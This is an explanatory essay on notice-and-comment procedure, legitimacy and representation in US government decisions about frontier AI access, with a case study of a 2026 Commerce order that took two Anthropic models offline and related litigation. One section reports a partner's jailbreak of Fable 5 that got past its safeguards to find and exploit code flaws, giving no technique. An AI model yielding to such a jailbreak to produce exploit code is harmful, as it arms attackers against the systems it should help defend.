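# Public Notice, Comment and Representation in Government Decisions about Frontier AI

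## What notice, comment and representation mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to decide which of these models companies may release, who may use them before the general public, and on what conditions. An access rule is any such decision, whether officials issue it as a regulation, an order to one company or a request. Trusted partners are the organisations that may use a restricted model before everyone else.

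A rule about who can use a frontier AI model affects many more people than the officials and the handful of developers who discuss it. A hospital among the trusted partners can search its own software for flaws with the best tool available, but other hospitals have to wait, possibly while attackers use something nearly as good. Security firms, universities, labour unions and foreign customers also gain or lose depending on who gets access. Public notice lets these groups learn of a decision while it can still change, and a comment period lets them send evidence and objections to the officials in charge. Representation goes further by putting someone who speaks for them on the body that advises or decides.

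### Three grounds of legitimacy

Political theorists use the word legitimacy for the quality that gives people who lose from a decision a reason to accept it. Scharpf (2006) argues in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that people who share beliefs about legitimacy feel obliged to comply with a policy even when it runs against their interests and they could easily evade it. Without those beliefs, he argues, a government either fails to govern or has to turn a free society into a police state. The need for justification also grows with the interests at stake, so a rule that keeps a company's best product off the open market for three months needs a stronger argument than a rule about the layout of a form.

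Two of the usual arguments for obeying government go back to Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, reads "government by the people" as the idea that binding decisions should come from the preferences of those they bind, so that people obey laws they have in some sense given themselves. This is input legitimacy, and it depends on who took part. "Government for the people" supports output legitimacy, which depends on how well government works. On this view, people should obey because government deals with problems they cannot solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

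Scharpf notes in a footnote to his 2006 paper that output legitimacy is not the same as satisfaction with a result, because arguments about legitimacy only become relevant when somebody is dissatisfied. Anyone claiming output legitimacy has to identify structures and procedures that generally keep policy in the common interest, such as independent courts or officials who answer to voters. A government therefore cannot justify an AI access rule just by observing that no disaster followed it.

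That leaves the question of how the decision was made. Systems theorists had described politics as citizens' demands going in and government decisions coming out, and said little about what happened in between. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) called the quality of this middle part throughput legitimacy, and added government "with the people" to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) lists its criteria as accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to organised groups outside government.

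Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both. For example, a flawless comment period would not justify an access rule that kept a harmless model from hospitals, while a secret process could discredit a rule that was right. They also concede that their criteria can conflict. A process that admits many participants of one kind, such as businesses, may become more open but less balanced.

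All three authors wrote about the European Union, where elections are only indirectly connected to most decisions. A US president can claim more input legitimacy than the European Commission, and defenders of fast executive action on AI will make that claim with some justification. But Scharpf himself calls elections an extremely crude way to express preferences, because a voter passes one judgment on a whole range of policies. Votes carry almost no information about which hospitals should get a model first, so officials have to collect that kind of information in some other way.

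### Notice and comment, step by step

The most developed procedure for collecting public comment in the United States comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946 to govern how agencies make rules and issue orders and to let courts review them. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) described the purpose of the act's rulemaking section as guaranteeing the public a chance to participate. That section is now section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, and its procedure is called notice and comment. The act also provides for formal rulemaking, which involves a trial-like hearing, but few statutes call for it.

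To see how the steps fit together, suppose that Congress has given the Commerce Department authority over the release of AI models. The department wants a rule for models that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. For 90 days after releasing such a model, a developer could offer it only to organisations on a list that the department keeps.

The department begins by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, requires the notice to describe the proceedings, name the legal authority for the rule, and give either its terms or the subjects and issues involved. Levin (2025) notes in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that since 2023 agencies have also had to post a short plain-language summary online, and that lower courts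 have long required them to disclose the scientific data underlying a proposal. For the invented rule, that data would include the test results that led the department to choose its threshold and its 90 days. Some of those results might help attackers, so the department would have to work out how much it could safely publish.

During the comment period that follows, the department must let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments, and may also hold an oral hearing. Section 553 sets no minimum length for this period and does not require commenters to have expertise or citizenship. The department must then consider what it receives. Levin points out that this cannot require a person to read every submission when a single proposal may attract millions, and a federal advisory body on procedure accepts that officials need not read each of many identical letters.

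The department must also respond to significant comments, though section 553 contains no explicit duty to do so. Courts first treated responding as part of reasoned decision-making. The Supreme Court later described it as a procedural duty in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), saying that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". A comment is commonly considered significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. If an association of rural hospitals sent figures to show that none of its members could meet the conditions for the list, and proposed a shared account for small hospitals, the department would have to respond. It could probably ignore a letter stating only that the rule will hurt innovation.

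It is hard to tell which comments an agency must answer. Levin describes two tax cases in which federal appeals courts considered the same comment on the same Treasury regulation. The Eleventh Circuit found that the Treasury had answered it too briefly. The Sixth Circuit found that it needed no answer, because the commenter had not explained how its concern related to the text of the rule. The practical lesson for a hospital association is to explain that connection specifically.

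When the department adopts the rule, it must publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In practice, agencies write long preambles that address the objections, because no court today would uphold a major rule on a truly concise statement. The rule can then take effect after at least 30 days. For major rules, broadly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, another statute generally requires 60 days. Agencies must follow the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule, and any interested person may petition an agency to make a new rule or change an old one.

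Finally, someone harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. Judges set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the agency has not reasonably explained it. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how much a single comment can matter. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed an air-pollution plan for 23 states. Industry commenters objected that the plan might no longer be worth its cost if it covered fewer states, and legal disputes later removed about half of the 23. The Supreme Court halted the plan because the agency had not given a reasoned reply to the objection. Four dissenting justices wrote that only one comment in a large file had raised the point, ambiguously at best, and that the error had probably made no difference.

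Critics of the procedure cite *Ohio v. EPA* as an example of its drawbacks. Well-funded groups can submit large numbers of objections, each of which might become a ground for a lawsuit, and this slows rulemaking, which lawyers call ossification. Levin acknowledges the problem but still defends the duty to reply, largely because it relies on commenters to identify the issues that matter. In 2011, Congress considered the alternative of a fixed checklist for every rule, which would have made agencies write about matters that nobody had raised.

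The procedure also does not give everyone an equal voice. Levin cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who concludes that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants. Studies of particular rulemakings can test this claim. Weinberg still values what he calls the right to be taken seriously. People who lose in a rulemaking can read why the government preferred another course and judge whether the stated reason answers their objection.

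This right belongs to the public more than to any one commenter. A notice-and-comment proceeding has no parties, and a hospital that never commented can sue over a rule that injures it. A union that sent an excellent comment and got no answer probably cannot sue on that ground alone, because the Supreme Court has held that losing a procedural right, without some concrete harm, is not enough to sue in federal court.

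### Rules and orders

The procedure described so far applies to rules, but much of what a government might do about a frontier model would not count as a rule. The *Administrative Procedure Act* guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure, divides agency decision-making under the statute into rulemaking, which produces rules, and adjudication, which produces orders. Section 551 defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. It defines an order as a final disposition in any other matter, including licensing. A licence includes almost any form of permission, so a decision to grant, refuse, suspend or attach conditions to one developer's permission is an order.

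Rulemaking and adjudication procedures protect different people. Levin traces this distinction to *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), in which the Supreme Court established that the constitutional guarantee of due process generally does not apply to rulemaking. The public gets notice and comment instead. Adjudication procedures are meant to be fair to the individual whose case the agency is deciding, and how much of a hearing that person gets depends on the statute and the interest at stake. Outsiders have no general right to comment because the case is assumed to concern mainly the party before the agency.

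That assumption holds less well for frontier models. Suppose the Commerce Department drops its 90-day rule and instead refuses one developer permission to release one model. The order applies formally to a single company, but it effectively decides what thousands of hospitals, firms and laboratories may use, and none of them has a place in the proceeding. The company can argue its own case, but its interests may differ from those of its customers, and it may prefer a quiet settlement to a public argument with its regulator.

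The boundary is also less firm than the two labels suggest, because a rule may have "particular applicability" and so address a single company. Under Section 553, an agency need not publish notice in the Federal Register when it names the persons subject to a rule and serves them personally, or when they otherwise have actual notice. Naming everyone would be impractical in most industries, but where only a few companies build frontier models, an agency could do it. People who only use the models might then not learn of the rule until it took effect.

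### Ways around the procedure

Even a decision that is plainly a rule can be made without notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), sorts the exceptions in section 553 of the APA into four groups. The APA also does not cover the President's own acts.

One group of exceptions depends on subject matter. Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, or public property, grants, benefits or contracts. The government could therefore write conditions on access into its own contract with a developer without inviting public comment. The scope of "foreign affairs" is disputed. In a March notice, the State Department (2025) declared that all federal efforts to control the transfer of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across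 US borders are a foreign affairs function. On that reading, a rule against sending a model's weights abroad would not require public notice or comment.

Courts may well disagree with the declaration. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, predict that courts will reject it. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Trade Regulations Exempt from Notice and Comment, State Department Declares*, notes that the Court of International Trade had already rejected a similar defence in a case about tariffs on Chinese goods. The court limited the exemption to matters where public rulemaking would "provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". The hypothetical 90-day rule applies to hospitals in Ohio as well as customers in Oslo, so even the State Department's reading would cover only part of it.

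Congress can also write an exemption into another statute, as it has for export controls. Agencies need no public procedure to issue guidance (interpretative rules and general statements of policy) because it is not legally binding. The Commerce Department could publish a policy statement recommending a 90-day wait, or ask for one by telephone. A developer that sells to the government, or expects to need its permission later, might comply as promptly as it would with a regulation. Outsiders would then face the same restriction, but there would be no file of comments and perhaps no legal act for a court to review.

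Agencies most often skip notice and comment by using the good-cause exception, which can apply when a rule is urgent. An agency may use it when it finds, "for good cause", that notice and comment are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and it must put the finding and brief reasons into the rule. With a separate finding of good cause, it may also waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The Congressional Research Service cites a government audit which found that, from 2003 to 2010, agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules without a notice of proposed rulemaking. They relied on good cause for about 77 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of all major rules. In April 2025 the President directed agencies to invoke good cause when they repeal regulations that they consider unlawful.

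Judges make the final decision on whether good cause exists, and most say they read the exception narrowly. They are most likely to accept it when delay would threaten public health or safety and the agency has documented the threat. A rule on access to a model with dangerous hacking skills could qualify if officials had test results showing those skills. A general claim that AI is advancing quickly would be a much weaker justification.

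An agency that claims urgency often issues an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without prior comment and invites comments afterwards. The agency typically promises to answer the comments and publish a final version, and in the meantime the interim rule binds like any other. Agencies often don't keep these promises, which weakens an otherwise sensible-looking way to act quickly on AI and consider objections later. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies did not respond to comments on about a third of the major interim rules of 2003 to 2010. A later analysis found that agencies never issued a replacement for 69 per cent of interim final rules under President Obama and 82 per cent in President Trump's first term.

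Legal scholars also disagree about how much a late comment period is worth. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a final rule that had begun as an interim one. It held that the agencies had taken all the required steps, though in an unusual order, and did not have to prove that they had kept an open mind. Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson object that officials grow more committed to a text the further they go with it, so comments on a finished rule change less. Levin accepts that officials become committed in this way, but would keep such final rules in force as long as the agency has answered the significant comments. He thinks challengers should ask a court to suspend the interim rule right after it appears. When time is short, agencies can also hear from people informally through requests for information, targeted outreach and listening sessions,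 which ACUS lists in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*.

The APA's requirements for agencies do not apply to the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Secretary counted overseas military personnel, and a trial court found the method arbitrary. The Supreme Court reversed because the case involved no final agency action that it could review under the APA, and it held that the President is not an "agency" under the act. The law-review article *Constraining the Statutory President* explains that, as a result, presidents need not give notice, take comments or explain themselves as an agency must, even when they use powers that come only from statute. Courts can still hear claims that a president has violated the Constitution.

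Officials who carry out a president's instructions do not automatically share the exemption. *Ninth Circuit Holds Agency Action Directed by Executive Order Arbitrary and Capricious* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment, discusses *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found an agency's action unlawful even though an executive order had directed it. If the President restricts a model directly under a statute, the APA gives nobody a right to comment, but if the President tells the Commerce Department to do it by regulation, the department may still owe the public an explanation.

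### A scale of participation

Notice and comment is one of several ways to involve outsiders, all of which can be called "participation" despite large differences between them. Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a 1969 article on US anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, ranked them on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The lowest rungs were exercises that only looked like participation, such as committees that lent their names to plans they had not shaped. The next three were informing, consultation and what she called placation, which she classed as tokenism. She classed the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, as degrees of real power.

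A shorter scale of five steps is enough for access rules. At the lowest step, the government informs people of a decision. At the second, it consults them by inviting their views, but has no legal duty to answer. At the third, a group has a seat on an advisory committee, which gives it regular access to officials and perhaps to their papers, but the officials still make the decision. In the United States, a statute on balanced membership and open meetings sometimes applies to these committees. At the fourth, the group has a vote, though others may outvote it. At the fifth, it has a veto and can stop a decision that everyone else supports.

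Arnstein's examples show how little influence the lower steps can give people. At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that the meeting itself was participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic. She was almost as critical of advisory seats. If the appointees are hand-picked, answer to no constituency and sit in a minority, the people in power can easily outvote and outmanoeuvre them. But she also described a consultation that worked, even though the residents had no vote. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their cheques, which the planners hadn't known, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

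Her main complaint about consultation was that it came with no assurance that officials would take anyone's concerns into account. Notice and comment meets part of this complaint, so it belongs a little above plain consultation on the scale. Officials have to deal with a good argument because they must reply to comments and could be sued, although they may still reject it. An advisory seat may bring more or less influence than notice and comment, depending on whether the committee meets before or after the decision.

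Giving outsiders more power can have drawbacks. Scharpf observes that each additional veto holder makes a government less able to act, which is a serious problem if a model poses an imminent danger. Someone also has to choose who represents "workers" or "the public", and Arnstein herself warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. Nurses, programmers and translators, for example, may want different things from the same access rule.

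Five questions make it possible to compare decisions that took very different legal forms:

1. Notice: did people outside the government and the company learn of the decision before it took effect?
2. Comment: could they respond while officials could still change it?
3. Reasons: did the government publish its grounds and answer the main objections?
4. Review: could a court or another independent body set the decision aside?
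5. Representation: did the people it affects have someone at the table, and with a voice, a vote or a veto?

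## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by private letter, without giving public notice or inviting comment. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a more powerful version, only to selected organisations because it was worried about the model's hacking ability.

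### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own staff, use either model, wherever that person lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

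The public learned of the order from Anthropic. Bloomberg made the order's text public on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for four more days approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the stronger model, while the general public could use neither. Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model to partners whose names it had given to officials.

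On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of those commitments are still undisclosed, and that the letter neither sets criteria for reimposing the requirement nor promises notice, a hearing or an appeal. Users may notice a lasting effect, since HSF Kramer (2026), a third law firm, reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect their citizenship and nationality.

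### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls mostly operate through published regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what goods, software and technology need an export licence. Amending these regulations takes time and alerts everyone, including the buyers the government wants to stop. BIS can avoid both problems by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once.

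According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS usually sends such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers, often in China, who may be involved in weapons programmes. It often follows up with a public restriction. HSF Kramer mentions letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025. Secrecy does fairly little harm to outsiders in these cases because each letter concerns one seller and a few buyers. The June letter was the same kind of instrument, but it covered a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could formally still have applied for licences, but nobody could have processed one for every foreign user.

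The procedure inside government is lighter too. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, even though it creates a licence requirement.

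Lutnick cited two legal grounds, section 744.22(b) of the regulations and a provision on "interim controls" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. That fits a fear of foreign spies using Mythos to break into American networks, but the letter also covered uses it fits much less well, such as a Canadian lawyer drafting contracts with Fable. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to support a worldwide requirement that ignores country and purpose.

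### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Neither ground helps the government unless an export takes place. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable, text travels to Canada, but the model stays on servers under Anthropic's control. It would much more clearly be an export to send abroad the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The regulations also contain a "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This could cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but ordinary users never see them.

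The argument therefore depends on what counts as a "release". The Harvard essay quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. The essay also draws a comparison with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and a computer turns into object code that people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code.

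That comparison matters because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Commerce could argue that a user who can copy a model's abilities this way has in effect received the technology. Anthropic would find that argument awkward to dismiss, because it has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But the essay argues that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

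BIS's earlier advisory opinions also count against the order. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

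*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested a way for the government to avoid the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so if an answer from Mythos contained what someone needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be the export. Rozenshtein, a law professor who also filed a brief for Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon, called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". But he wrote this before the letter was public, and the published text fits his theory poorly because it names the models and doesn't mention individual answers. The critics have the stronger argument under the regulations as BIS had explained them up to June, though no court has settled the question.

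### An exemption from the APA, and a comment period in the same statute

Even if Commerce had the authority, the APA would not have required it to consult anyone. Section 4821 of title 50, as printed in the U.S. Code, exempts functions under this part of the Export Control Reform Act from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5, with two narrow exceptions. Section 553 contains the notice and comment requirements, and sections 554 to 557 cover hearings. Sections 701 to 706 allow people to sue agencies and include the rule against arbitrary and capricious decisions.

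This goes much further than the good-cause exception, because an export official does not have to find that the matter is urgent, and someone who thinks the decision is irrational cannot bring the usual APA claim.

Yet Congress put a separate comment requirement into the same statute. Section 4817, which FindLaw reproduces, orders the President to run a regular interagency process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The process must draw on public and classified information, weigh the effect of controls on American development, and "include a notice and comment period". The exemption in section 4821 removes duties in title 5, but this duty is in title 50. Congress evidently intended the requirement to have effect. *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments*, an alert by the law firm Akin Gump on the first comment round in 2018,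 describes an ongoing "regular-order" process with public notice and comment. In 2020 BIS invited comments again, on how to define and identify foundational technologies.

Whether "interim controls" are exempt from this requirement depends on how subsections (a) and (b) of section 4817 are read together. Subsection (b) requires the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It allows interim controls for this purpose, such as telling someone that an export needs a licence.

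An "is informed" letter is plainly one of the permitted interim controls, so Commerce can use one before it writes a regulation. On this reading, a letter can replace the later regulation, but the technology must already have been identified through the process in subsection (a), which includes a comment period.

The government could reply that Congress required a comment period in the process as a whole, and did not clearly require a new one for each technology, so the earlier rounds were enough. It could also reply that "interim" makes little sense if months of comment must come first. The first reply is stronger, but it still depends on Commerce having identified an emerging technology that covers Fable or Mythos, and Commerce has not publicly pointed to such an identification. Kessler may be right in his testimony that an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review, but identifying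 an emerging technology does require that review.

The statute may limit the order in another way. Section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use it against anything described in section 1702(b), which protects the export of "informational materials", among other things. A model's answers arguably belong in that category, but the exemption from the APA has closed the usual route for getting a court to hear that argument.

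### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use the model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims that the order exceeds the powers Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Its complaint also raises the argument about informational materials. A claim that officials lacked the power to act is generally harder to win than a claim that they reasoned badly, but it depends less on the APA.

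Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer binds anyone. Legion could argue that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the order, but the court does not appear to have ruled. Anthropic, which had the most obvious grounds to sue, chose to negotiate.

### Two accounts of the danger

The public learned the government's account mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could jailbreak Fable, meaning get past its safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they used export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler later denied that the decision rested on a phone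 call from Amazon's chief executive and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

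The accounts differ more over how serious the result was than over what happened. Spencer Fane reports that the Amazon researchers also produced code showing how to exploit the flaws, which sounds worse than repairing them, but that Anthropic reproduced the results in tests with weaker models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter shows that there was something to fix, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the flaw had been.

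Outside evidence would have been most useful for comparing Fable with other models. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, removing Fable took a tool from defenders while doing little to hinder attackers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made this objection and asked why officials had imposed no similar controls on other companies. The government may have had a good answer in its evaluation, but it did not publish one.

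### The Pentagon's designation, which courts did review

Anthropic was already fighting the government over another decision. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 the President ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The company received formal notice on 4 March. Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, two courts reviewed the designation.

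On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favor in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, breached the procurement statute, made an arbitrary decision and denied Anthropic due process. Anthropic had known that officials disliked its contract terms, but it had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk before they barred it from government work. It learned the factual basis for that claim only by suing.

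The judge thought an earlier hearing could have changed the result. The Pentagon's four-page risk memorandum rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained in court that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An exchange of letters in February might have resolved that concern.

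The ruling allows officials to act first in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government freezes it. Without such a need, they must give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. The judge took this standard partly from a D.C. Circuit (2026) decision issued nine days earlier. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in favour of Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". A general appeal to national security was not enough, especially because the government had filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

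The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, normally gives a company 30 days' notice and an opportunity to respond, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Hegseth skipped the notice by claiming urgency. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the small news site Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any error in skipping notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority also held that the need for speed allowed a hearing after the exclusion instead of before it.

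The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other statute, which defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly. The two rulings are harder to reconcile on notice. The California judge would not assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information, while the Washington majority treated his later refusal as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. That inference seems too quick. After telling the public in February that "This decision is final", Hegseth had a reason to refuse that he would not have had a month before. The claim of urgency also seems inconsistent with the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude.

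Judge Karen Henderson dissented, mainly because she thought the statute covered deception and sabotage but not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues, among other things, that Hegseth skipped a step Congress required. In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

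### The five questions

The June order did not give adequate notice to anyone outside the government, except whoever had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice and its customers had none. There was also no opportunity for comment. Anthropic could argue its case during the negotiations, and the trusted partners benefited from them, but a firm like Legion could only sue. The reasons officials did give came out piecemeal, through a leaked letter, a former adviser and a congressional hearing.

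The Pentagon's designation initially gave no better notice than the June order. But because Anthropic could challenge the designation in court, the government had to produce its memorandum, and the public could see how little was in it. The litigation also gave outsiders a limited voice. In the Washington case, 15 friend-of-the-court briefs supported Anthropic, from groups as different as Catholic theologians, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, and one supported the government. Neither the people behind these briefs nor those who depended on Fable in June took part in the officials' decisions.

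### The case for acting without notice

A defender of the June order would first argue that to invite useful comments, Commerce would have had to describe the jailbreak, or at least confirm that a serious one existed, while millions of people could still try it. An attacker needs only a few days with a jailbroken model, and nobody can recall the exploits it has already written. A mistaken shutdown can end as soon as officials change their minds, and the June shutdown lasted 18 days. Congress also foresaw the need for speed when it exempted export controls from the APA and named the private letter as a lawful kind of interim control.

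If the government's assessment of the jailbreak was right, this is a good argument for switching the model off on a Friday evening and explaining later. Even the California judge's standard would probably allow that. But the argument gets weaker with each day the model stays offline. Once Fable was down, officials could have published a summary without the technical details and asked hospitals, security firms and other users how the shutdown was affecting them. By 30 June Anthropic had fixed the flaw, so describing it carried much less risk. Lutnick still ended the matter through a private agreement whose terms the people who had lost access could not read.

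## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to address the same danger. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show officials their most capable models before anyone else used them. The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, but the White House chose not to publish it, even though it is reportedly not classified. Most of what outsiders know about its contents therefore comes from journalists with sources close to the talks.

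### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the main job to the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, which acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. They had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to be a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not where the threshold was.

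The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March. The order doesn't limit how long they may then have exclusive access, so everyone else might wait five weeks or five months.

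The head start is sensible because it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Another part of the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no way to apply, so a rural hospital depends on a developer or an official to think of including it.

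Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. Commerce could therefore demand licences from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order, because it relied on export-control law. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a hospital that officials passed over could not sue under it.

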